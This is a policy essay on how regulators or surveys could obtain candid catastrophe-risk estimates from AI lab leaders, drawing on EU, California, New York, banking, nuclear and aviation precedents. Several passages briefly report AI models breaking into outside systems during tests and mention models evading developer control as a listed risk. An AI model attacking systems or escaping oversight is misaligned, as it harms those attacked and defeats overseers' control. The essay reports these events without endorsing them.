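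A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases the model. For each systemic risk, the report must include an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate doesn't have to be numerical. Under the code, it can be a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, a score such as "moderate", or a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A company can therefore meet the requirement by writing "unlikely", whether it means 1% or 20%.

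Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts they have made with other companies. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has considered using forecasts of computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data supply that combine estimates from the whole industry. To keep the companies' own estimates independent, the Commission would have to collect them before showing anyone the joint forecast.

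The AI Office receives the full report, except for anything national security law requires the company to remove, and must keep it confidential. The public gets at most a summary without commercial secrets. The code sets no fines, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that gives false or misleading information in response to a formal request.

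The reports will probably look reassuring even if no company understates its estimates. Under the code, a signatory can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so every report that accompanies a release should contain that judgment. A company that judged the risks unacceptable would hold the model back, and the AI Office would have no release report for that model to compare with the others.

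The reports also reveal little about what chief executives believe. The code divides responsibility for risk between a board committee, the executives who run research or products, and at least one executive outside those businesses, such as a chief risk officer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for this division. Dividing responsibility this way makes sense for managing risk, but the resulting estimate is the company's assessment of one model, and nobody asks the chief executive for her own estimate of the danger from AI.

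### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and took effect the following January. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind the law lists, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

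Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and, for each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries are normally due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. This rule matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as the break-ins during tests showed in July 2026. The California Legislature's digest of the law says the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

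SB 53 doesn't require a probability. A developer can comply by describing how it assessed a risk and what it concluded.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so a company might break it if its chief executive told a reporter that the risk of an AI catastrophe was 1% while believing it was 20%. But the law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because there is no agreed way to calculate this risk, the attorney general would struggle to show that 1% was unreasonable without a document in which the chief executive gave a higher number.

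Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and model reports as California. It therefore doesn't require a probability either. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of safety incidents and, as in California, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

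The original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and violations included giving false information. The governor's office then announced lower limits of $1 million and $3 million, according to a briefing on Mondaq. Even the original fines would be small compared with what a leading lab could lose if a frank estimate delayed its next model.

### The Bank of England's survey of executives

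The Bank of England has come closer than any AI regulator to asking executives for the probability of a disaster. Since 2009 it has surveyed firms about twice a year on risks to the UK financial system. Respondents are generally the executives in charge of risk management or the firm's funding. The Bank's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) reports that 57 firms, or 66% of those invited, took part in early 2026, including banks, insurers, hedge funds, pension funds and large companies outside finance.

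In its questionnaire, the Bank of England (2025) asks executives, "what is the probability of a high-impact event in the UK financial system", over the next 12 months and then over one to three years. They choose one of five verbal answers. The table shows their answers from early 2026.

| Probability of a high-impact event | Within 12 months | In 1–3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0% | 2% |
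| High | 23% | 42% |
| Medium | 47% | 46% |
| Low | 26% | 11% |
| Very low | 4% | 0% |

The Bank averages the answers, counting "very high" as 1, "high" as 0.5, "medium" as 0, "low" as −0.5 and "very low" as −1. The average for the next 12 months was −5.3%. It has ranged from −36.1% in early 2014 to 41.1% in late 2019. The average hides disagreement, since one "very high" and one "very low" give the same result as two answers of "medium".

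Nobody can score this survey properly. The questionnaire doesn't define a high-impact event or attach percentages to the words, so an executive who answers "high" could mean 10% or 60%. The peak in late 2019 probably reflected worry about Brexit more than foresight about the Covid pandemic, which threw markets into turmoil a few months later. The Bank then paused the survey until late 2021, so it has no readings from the worst of the crisis.

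Informational herding is also possible in the survey, because the Bank publishes the previous results, lists example risks in the questionnaire, and asks executives whether they agree with its latest assessment. In early 2026, 95% of executives named geopolitical risk among their top five. Herding could explain that agreement, but so could common information. Almost a third named AI, up from about a fifth six months earlier. Those who named it were mainly concerned about overvalued AI shares and unemployment.

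Executives have good reasons to respond. The survey takes no more than ten minutes, and the Bank promises not to share individual answers outside the organisation. The Bank also supervises many of the respondents, so they may want to seem cooperative. Most importantly, the survey asks about the whole financial system, so an executive who answers "high" isn't accusing her own firm of anything. A lab leader would probably also find it easier to answer about the AI industry than about her own company, but her own company is what she knows most about.

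### What made banks and nuclear operators comply

In the United States, bank examiners inspect a bank's books and rate its capital, management and other features, and the bank may not publish the rating. Banks cooperate because they need a licence and deposit insurance, and because lying to an examiner is a crime. In 2006, Congress also removed one reason for holding back by letting a bank show its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

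But confidentiality and legal powers haven't stopped banks from shading their risk estimates. Regulators let some large banks use their own estimates of borrowers' default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold, and lower estimates mean less capital. In a 2018 paper, Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' estimates for the same borrowers, using loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones, even though the supervisor could compare them with other banks' estimates and, eventually, with actual defaults.

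Estimates of trading losses are easier for regulators to check than estimates of AI catastrophe. Under international rules from 1996, a bank states a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If its estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed that amount two or three times in 250 trading days. If they exceed it ten times or more, the supervisor raises the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement from three to four. The supervisor therefore gets 250 tests of the bank's honesty and skill in a year of trading, but an estimate of AI catastrophe by 2035 can be tested only once.

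Nuclear regulators ask about events almost as rare as the ones that worry lab leaders. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers list the ways an accident could start, trace the failures that would have to follow each one, and multiply the probabilities. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used this method to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers criticized the study in 1978 for understating its uncertainty, but interest in the method revived after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

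In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its authority over licences to make every US operator look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Operators did this with probabilistic assessments. Ten years later the commission gave them a reason to keep the assessments up to date. Operators could now support a request to change a plant or its procedures by showing that the change would add less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage.

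The method makes it harder to shade an estimate, because an engineer who wants a lower total has to change an input that an inspector can check. But one wrong assumption can still make the result far too low. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. An engineer who assumes the failures are independent will calculate that both pumps fail once in 10,000 times. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both fail about once in 900 times.

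By 2011, at least five power reactors worldwide had suffered severe core damage in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. That rate is far higher than the 1975 estimate, although the 1975 study covered only two American designs. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled their cooling.

AI companies have no equivalent of decades of pump records, so risk models like Murray and colleagues' must rely on expert judgement for many inputs. A regulator could require companies to break their estimates into steps. It would then learn which assumptions matter most, even if it couldn't trust the total.

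### Convergence on a safe figure

Regulators use estimates to decide what to do. Suppose lab leaders expect restrictions if they report 10% or more, and expect blame after an accident if they reported less than 2%. Three leaders whose real estimates are 1%, 8% and 30% might then report 2%, 8% and 9%. If they don't know exactly where the limits are, they may all report something near 5%. A shared deadline wouldn't prevent this, because they could all work out the safe figure from the same official guidance, perhaps with help from the same law firms. The regulator might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation that the risk is about 5%.

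The pressures to report low and high estimates may not be equally strong. After an accident, a company that had reported a 2% chance of catastrophe could say it made an honest mistake, while one that had reported 20% and released the model anyway would have given prosecutors evidence that it knew the danger. Fear of blame could therefore push estimates down as well as up. A company that wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford might still have a reason to report a high number.

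Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer may consider going further because its competitors have already released potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories in July to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company that relies on one has another reason to skew its estimates, because it benefits from rating its rivals' models as dangerous and its own contribution as small. The form with separate questions about one company and all six could expose this pattern.

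The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are an early test of what happens to companies that disclose bad news. In July, both companies disclosed break-ins by their models. OpenAI's had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

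Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such work, since it exempts research. If the Commission's view prevails, a company's risk assessments could become evidence in a case against it. Its lawyers would then have good reason to vet every number before the company sent it to the AI Office.

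But this episode doesn't show that the Commission punishes candour. The investigations would concern break-ins that had actually happened, and the victims could have revealed them if the companies had stayed silent. The code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so disclosure may not have been optional. An investigator might even be harsher on a company that had rated a break-in as very unlikely than on one that had predicted it and taken strong precautions. In that case, the threat of investigation would encourage higher estimates.

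### Making a candid answer safer

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by having a separate agency collect pilots' reports and giving the pilots some immunity. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. The FAA had started its own reporting programme a year earlier, but pilots didn't trust it. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

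A report can save a pilot from a penalty, but a lab leader who believes the risk is 20% hasn't broken any rule, so immunity would mostly protect her from the consequences of filling in the form. A law could still reassure her by barring anyone from using her estimate as evidence against her company or as the only reason for restricting its models. Under the EU's code, a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, but the code gives no such assurance about risk estimates.

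Even if immunity stops a regulator from singling out the most candid company, the government can still act on what it has learned. If five of six leaders privately put the risk at 25%, ministers would have good reason to consider restricting the whole industry. Leaders can foresee this, although one leader's answer has little influence on the combined result, as in an anonymous survey.

It would also help if the agency that collects disclosures did not enforce the rules. In the EU, the AI Office does both. New York's new office will administer the RAISE Act and enforce parts of it, while the attorney general will enforce other parts, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California comes closest to separating the two roles, since its emergency office receives the summaries and its attorney general brings the cases.

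The UK's AI Security Institute could be a suitable body to collect these estimates. It has tested frontier models for three years, so its staff could judge the reasons behind an estimate. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". But the institute is part of the government and hopes its work will inform formal standards, so a lab leader might reasonably expect ministers to hear about her estimate.

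A collector without legal powers also can't make leaders respond or open their files. Legislators could solve this by requiring companies to submit estimates to an independent collector and forbidding that collector to pass on individual answers. The regulator would learn only the combined result and which companies had failed to respond.

Comparing estimates with internal documents would make it riskier to lie. The EU's code already requires signatories to keep track of their main decisions about systemic risk and provide the information on request. In the United States, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor could check a leader's signed estimate against her company's board papers and tell the collector only whether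 the two were consistent. But the companies will choose the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them.

Some differences between the documents will be innocent. A board paper may cover one model over one year, while the form covers the whole industry until 2030. Leaders may also stop writing down their estimates if they know an auditor will read them. Greenspan similarly feared that publicity would make his colleagues' discussions bland. An auditor could catch a leader who told her board 20% and the regulator 2% in answer to the same question, but not one who told both 2% while believing the risk was higher.

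## Would executives take part?

All five designs need lab leaders to cooperate, except where a law compels disclosure. Their past behavior gives some evidence of how much they would cooperate. They have signed joint statements about the dangers of AI, and their companies have answered or ignored a regular safety survey.

### What leaders have signed

The best-known joint statement is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, a single sentence that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also lists Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, three other Anthropic founders and two co-founders of xAI as signatories. Its list includes nobody from Meta,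 whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he concentrates on the risks visible today.

On 4 June 2026, five heads of AI companies or divisions signed a letter about biological weapons: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It calls on legislators to make DNA suppliers check their orders. Signing committed the labs to little, because the new duties would fall on other companies. The letter also says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

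The third statement dealt more directly with the labs' own work. *Pacing the Frontier*, released on 28 July 2026, warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results, and asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing that research. Amodei is the only head of a large lab among the first twenty names on the list. The names near the top also include the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Jared Kaplan (Anthropic) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta). The most senior person there from Google DeepMind is Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer.

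Altman is not among those twenty, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously absent.

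None of the three statements required signatories to give a number. Mowshowitz thinks the July statement was deliberately and wisely vague, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk or agreeing that it was time to slow down. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign the same statement as someone who puts it at 50%. A survey would ask each of them for a specific estimate, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that the same people would answer one.

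### How many signers wanted anonymity

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the July list on the day of release. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave names and 267 were anonymous, so almost a quarter wanted their support counted without being identified.

Another letter, in February 2026, had a higher share of anonymous signers, about half of more than 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. It urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The February signers were pressing their own employers over an ongoing negotiation, whereas two of the main employers endorsed the July statement. This may explain the difference, although most of the February signers worked at Google, and Google staff may be more cautious. Neither letter's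 count includes people who were too nervous to sign even anonymously.

Organisers can check that a signer works at a lab without publishing the name. For the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety had signatories confirm their email addresses. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the February organisers also verified signatures while letting signers remain anonymous. The July statement's organisers evidently knew who was behind at least one alias, because an OpenAI employee known as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and they had preferred the pseudonym. These letters probably offered confidentiality rather than strict anonymity, and hundreds of lab staff accepted it.

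Executives may be less willing to rely on anonymity, since readers could identify them much more easily. The July list doesn't show whether any executive used the anonymous option, because anonymous entries give an employer but no job title.

Willingness to sign also differed between companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, made on the evening of 28 July, of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Those were equal to 9.8% of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is too high if some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. Famous researchers signed at a much higher rate than the 4% average, perhaps because the organisers approached them first. Anthropic's leaders would probably also be the easiest to recruit for a survey, so a panel made up mostly of willing leaders would lean towards Anthropic's view.

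### Which companies answer a safety survey

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year and sends each a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the questionnaire for the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

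Companies change their minds about this survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that a year earlier only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined since, and xAI has dropped out. By December 2025, five of the eight companies then graded were taking part. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) presented this as a win for transparency.

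Companies have a reason to reply because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators the institute grades. The five companies that answered in 2026 received the five highest grades, though Z.ai beat Alibaba by only a hundredth of a point. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given the graders more to credit.

But the survey's 34 questions are about topics like whistleblowing policies, outside testing and safety teams. A company's staff can draft those answers and its lawyers can approve them. Catastrophe estimates have to come from the leaders themselves, who can't support them by attaching a policy document.

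Leaders sometimes answer a more personal question in confidence. Axios reporters say they privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and almost all name a deadly engineered pathogen. This is in effect a small confidential survey, with only the pattern published. It also shows that leaders can agree on an answer that is comfortable for them, since a pathogen made by terrorists puts most of the blame on someone outside the lab.

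### What a lawyer would object to

A leader's written estimate can end up in court. In a US civil case, each side can demand documents from the other side and from outsiders, if the documents are relevant, proportionate to the case and not legally privileged. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out private journal entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI and Google also face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. After a larger accident, victims would want to know what leaders of the AI company involved had expected.

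A judge might consider an estimate of extinction by 2100 irrelevant to such a case. But if a chief executive had estimated a 5% chance that her company's next model would break into outside computers, and it later did, her estimate would be harder to exclude. Unfortunately, the narrow questions that create this legal risk are also the best protection against herding.

Whoever collects the estimates may be unable to keep a promise of secrecy. Researchers at Boston College promised former Northern Irish paramilitaries that their interviews would stay secret until they died. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the promise did not protect the interviews from subpoenas in a murder investigation, though it later reduced the number the college had to hand over.

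A share offering adds another legal risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and the executives who sign its registration statement if that document misstates or omits something important. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a statement of opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undercut it. Suppose a prospectus says that management believes its safeguards are adequate, but the chief executive has estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe in a confidential survey. Investors who lost money after an accident would cite that estimate as evidence that the prospectus was misleading.

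The legal protection that companies normally have for forward-looking statements doesn't cover an initial public offering. Companies preparing to sell shares also limit what executives say in public, since regulators can treat publicity as an illegal early sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing offerings in September 2026, so their lawyers had an easy reason to advise executives against taking part. But the legal risk comes mainly from inconsistency between what executives say and what the company tells investors. If a company printed its chief executive's 20% estimate in the prospectus, investors would find it harder to claim that it had misled them.

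Antitrust law is a weaker objection to a survey than to a slowdown. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts have sometimes treated exchanges of prices or production plans between rivals as evidence of such an agreement. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who both signed the July statement, mentioned antitrust as an obstacle to coordination. Although a probability of catastrophe isn't a price, an executive's reasons for it could reveal to rivals when the lab expects to finish its next model.

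US regulators once published a safe harbour for surveys among health care competitors, and other industries used it as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine at least five respondents, none with more than a quarter of the weight. The Justice Department withdrew the safe harbour in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection. A survey of six equally weighted lab leaders could still meet them if the collector waited more than three months to publish, but not if two leaders refused to take part.

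A chief executive's answer could leak without a court order, because lawyers, communications staff and perhaps a board would see it before she sent it, and any of them could pass it on. Hendrix (September 2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, pointed readers to a *New York Times* report on talk of doomsday inside the companies, so such conversations do get out.

Once a high number is public, opponents can use it for years. The Future of Life Institute's file on Altman still includes his 2015 remark that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, wrote in response to the July statement that a bridge would close at once if its engineers disagreed about its safety as sharply as AI experts disagree about AI. A published 20% would make that argument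 easier to make. Pressure can come from the other side too. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it.

Not every leader is free to decide whether to take part. Beijing has told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval, according to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek's leaders would presumably also need approval to answer a foreign survey about human extinction.

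### What a leader could gain

Executives who answer together share any criticism. If Amodei alone says 25%, critics can call it marketing or ask why he keeps building AI. If six leaders publish their estimates on the same day and five are above 10%, none of them stands out as an alarmist. After an accident, each could also point out that they had warned the government.

Leaders also want to influence policy. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and in September Amodei published a post called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Leaders who already argue for pacing AI might give estimates to strengthen their case, or at least to stop others from guessing at their views.

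Executives who want a coordinated slowdown have the strongest reason to answer. According to experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at each lab, in America and China, can see that the others want to slow down too. Independent estimates from rivals could be stronger evidence of this than a carefully worded letter.

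The same motive could distort the answers. A leader who believes the risk is 10% but wants governments to impose a slowdown may report 25%. She is also more likely to take part than a rival who opposes a slowdown, so the panel's estimates could overstate the industry's concern for both reasons. Promising that the results will influence policy would raise the response rate but worsen this bias.

### Which designs leaders would probably accept

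The table ranks the five designs from most to least acceptable. The order is an inference from the reasons above and from what leaders and their companies have already done. None of those actions involved giving a collector a personal catastrophe estimate.

| Design | Main reasons to refuse | Main reasons to accept | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidential survey, published in broad bands | Leaks and court discovery | Shared blame, little effort | Leaders tell reporters privately which risk worries them most |
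| 2. Disclosure to a regulator | Use against the company | Influence on policy, legal secrecy | Companies report risks under the EU's code |
| 3. Sealed estimates, opened with names | Political use, conflict with a prospectus | Evidence for a slowdown, nobody goes first | Leaders sign joint statements |
| 4. Scored forecasts | Years of work, public mistakes | A reputation for foresight | OpenAI predicted one of GPT-4's test scores |
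| 5. Bets for money | Insider-trading rules, employers' bans | Very little | OpenAI fired an employee who bet using its secrets |

A confidential survey comes first because the collector can design it to avoid most of the objections. Antitrust worries largely disappear if no rival sees individual answers, and a published range gives opponents less to quote than a named leader's estimate. But a range is also weaker evidence for a slowdown, since a sceptical government can't tell which leaders gave the high answers.

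Regulators rank second only because companies already have to file reports with them and can do so using words such as "unlikely". Asking a leader to volunteer her own number would rank lower, perhaps below sealed estimates, because the regulator can penalise her company and might use the number as evidence. A legal requirement would make executives' willingness largely irrelevant, but it would not make their answers candid.

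Sealed estimates rank above scored forecasts here, but the order could easily be reversed. Leaders who want attention for their warnings may like a public opening of the estimates, and those who enjoy being right may prefer a scoreboard. Forecasts rank lower because each leader would have to answer dozens of questions, many of them about incidents at her own company. If she gave a break-in a 30% chance and one happened, a plaintiff's lawyer could read out the forecast in court, even if her Brier score was good.

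Executives are much less likely to agree to betting than to any of the other methods. It offers rich people small winnings and exposes them to prosecution, and none of the three reasons for accepting is specific to betting.

### Taking part only if rivals do

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all backed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that every offer depends on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and that no company has promised to move first. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote "We can't do this unless everyone does" beside his signature in July.

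A survey could use this condition far more easily. Each leader would tell the collector privately that she will answer if all the others do, and the collector would announce the survey only when everyone had agreed. If anyone refused, the leaders who had agreed would know that somebody had, but the collector would not reveal who.

Requiring every leader to agree gives each one a veto. If each of six leaders has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all six agree only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), while at least five agree 66% of the time. The requirement may make each leader more willing, but even if each had a 90% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only 53% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a leader who is sure that xAI will refuse can also agree insincerely, appearing cooperative to the collector without ever having to answer.

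The collector can avoid some of this by asking each leader for the smallest group she would join. If three leaders would join only a group of at least four, two only a group of at least five, and one refuses outright, the survey can go ahead with five. Leaders could also name rivals who must take part, since Altman may care more about whether Amodei answers than whether the head of a smaller lab does.

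Other conditions address the legal objections. A US federal statistical agency could collect the answers under a 2002 law that bars it from releasing identifiable data for any non-statistical purpose without consent, and makes deliberate disclosure a felony. Any copy the leader keeps would need separate protection. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could obtain a paper company's file copies of its confidential census returns, even though the Census Bureau could not release its own. Congress protected such copies the next year, but only for the census. Legislators could extend similar protection to catastrophe estimates, or leaders could answer in person and keep no copy. Leaders who have already made a copy risk court penalties if they destroy it when a lawsuit is pending or likely.

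Asking executives about the whole industry, as the Bank of England asks about the whole financial system, would also reassure lawyers. Asking when a company isn't preparing to sell shares would avoid the strictest limits on publicity, though a listed company still has to keep its later filings consistent with what its leaders believe.

### What refusals do to the result

Suppose seven lab leaders receive a survey and five answer, with estimates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%. The median of those five is 10%. If the two who didn't answer both think the risk is close to zero, the median of all seven is 5%. If both are almost certain of catastrophe, it is 20%. Without assumptions about the missing answers, the collector knows only that the median of all seven lies between 5% and 20%.

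The economist Charles Manski developed this method for handling missing data, which reports the full range of results the data allow instead of a guess. The table applies it to the same five answers with different numbers of refusals.

| Leaders who refuse | Median of the whole group | Mean of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12.4% |
| One | 7.5–15% | 10.3–27% |
| Two | 5–20% | 8.9–37.4% |
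| Three | 3.5–22.5% | 7.8–45.3% |
| Four | 2–25% | 6.9–51.3% |

Refusals affect the mean much more than the median, because a single missing answer of 100% can move the mean a long way. But if more executives refuse than answer, the median for the whole group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Public statements can narrow the range if the collector trusts them. If one of the two refusers has called the risk "very low" and the collector takes this to mean below 5%, the upper limit for the median falls from 20% to 10%. But the survey exists because leaders may not say in public what they believe, so the collector should publish both ranges.

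### Whether refusers hold extreme views

Leaders with unusual estimates have more reason to refuse, so their answers may well be the ones missing from the results. A leader who puts the risk at 60% would have to explain why she is still building the technology, and one who puts it at 0.01% might look complacent or think the question too silly to answer. A leader whose estimate is close to the familiar range of 10–20% has little to lose by giving it.

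Suppose the seven executives' true estimates are 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 60%, and those with the lowest and highest estimates refuse to take part. The median stays at 10%, but the range shrinks from 0.1–60% to 2–25%. Readers would see rough agreement and might suspect herding, even though all five answered honestly and independently. If only those with high estimates refused, the published median would be too low.

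Some companies may have ignored the safety survey for reasons other than their leaders' having extreme estimates. xAI stopped answering even though Musk has publicly given an estimate of 10–20%, close to those of several people who speak freely. Beijing may have told DeepSeek not to answer. Altman has objected that nobody can know such a number, which he could believe whatever his level of worry. Similarly, Kevin Warsh withheld his interest-rate projection because he disliked the exercise, so his abstention did not show that his preferred rate was extreme.

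A collector can learn more by asking refusers why they declined and offering them an easier question. If the two refusers in the group of seven said only whether their estimates were above or below 10%, that would narrow the range for the median, which is now 5–20%. It would become 5–10% if both said below, or 10–20% if both said above. If one said above and the other below, the median would be exactly 10%.
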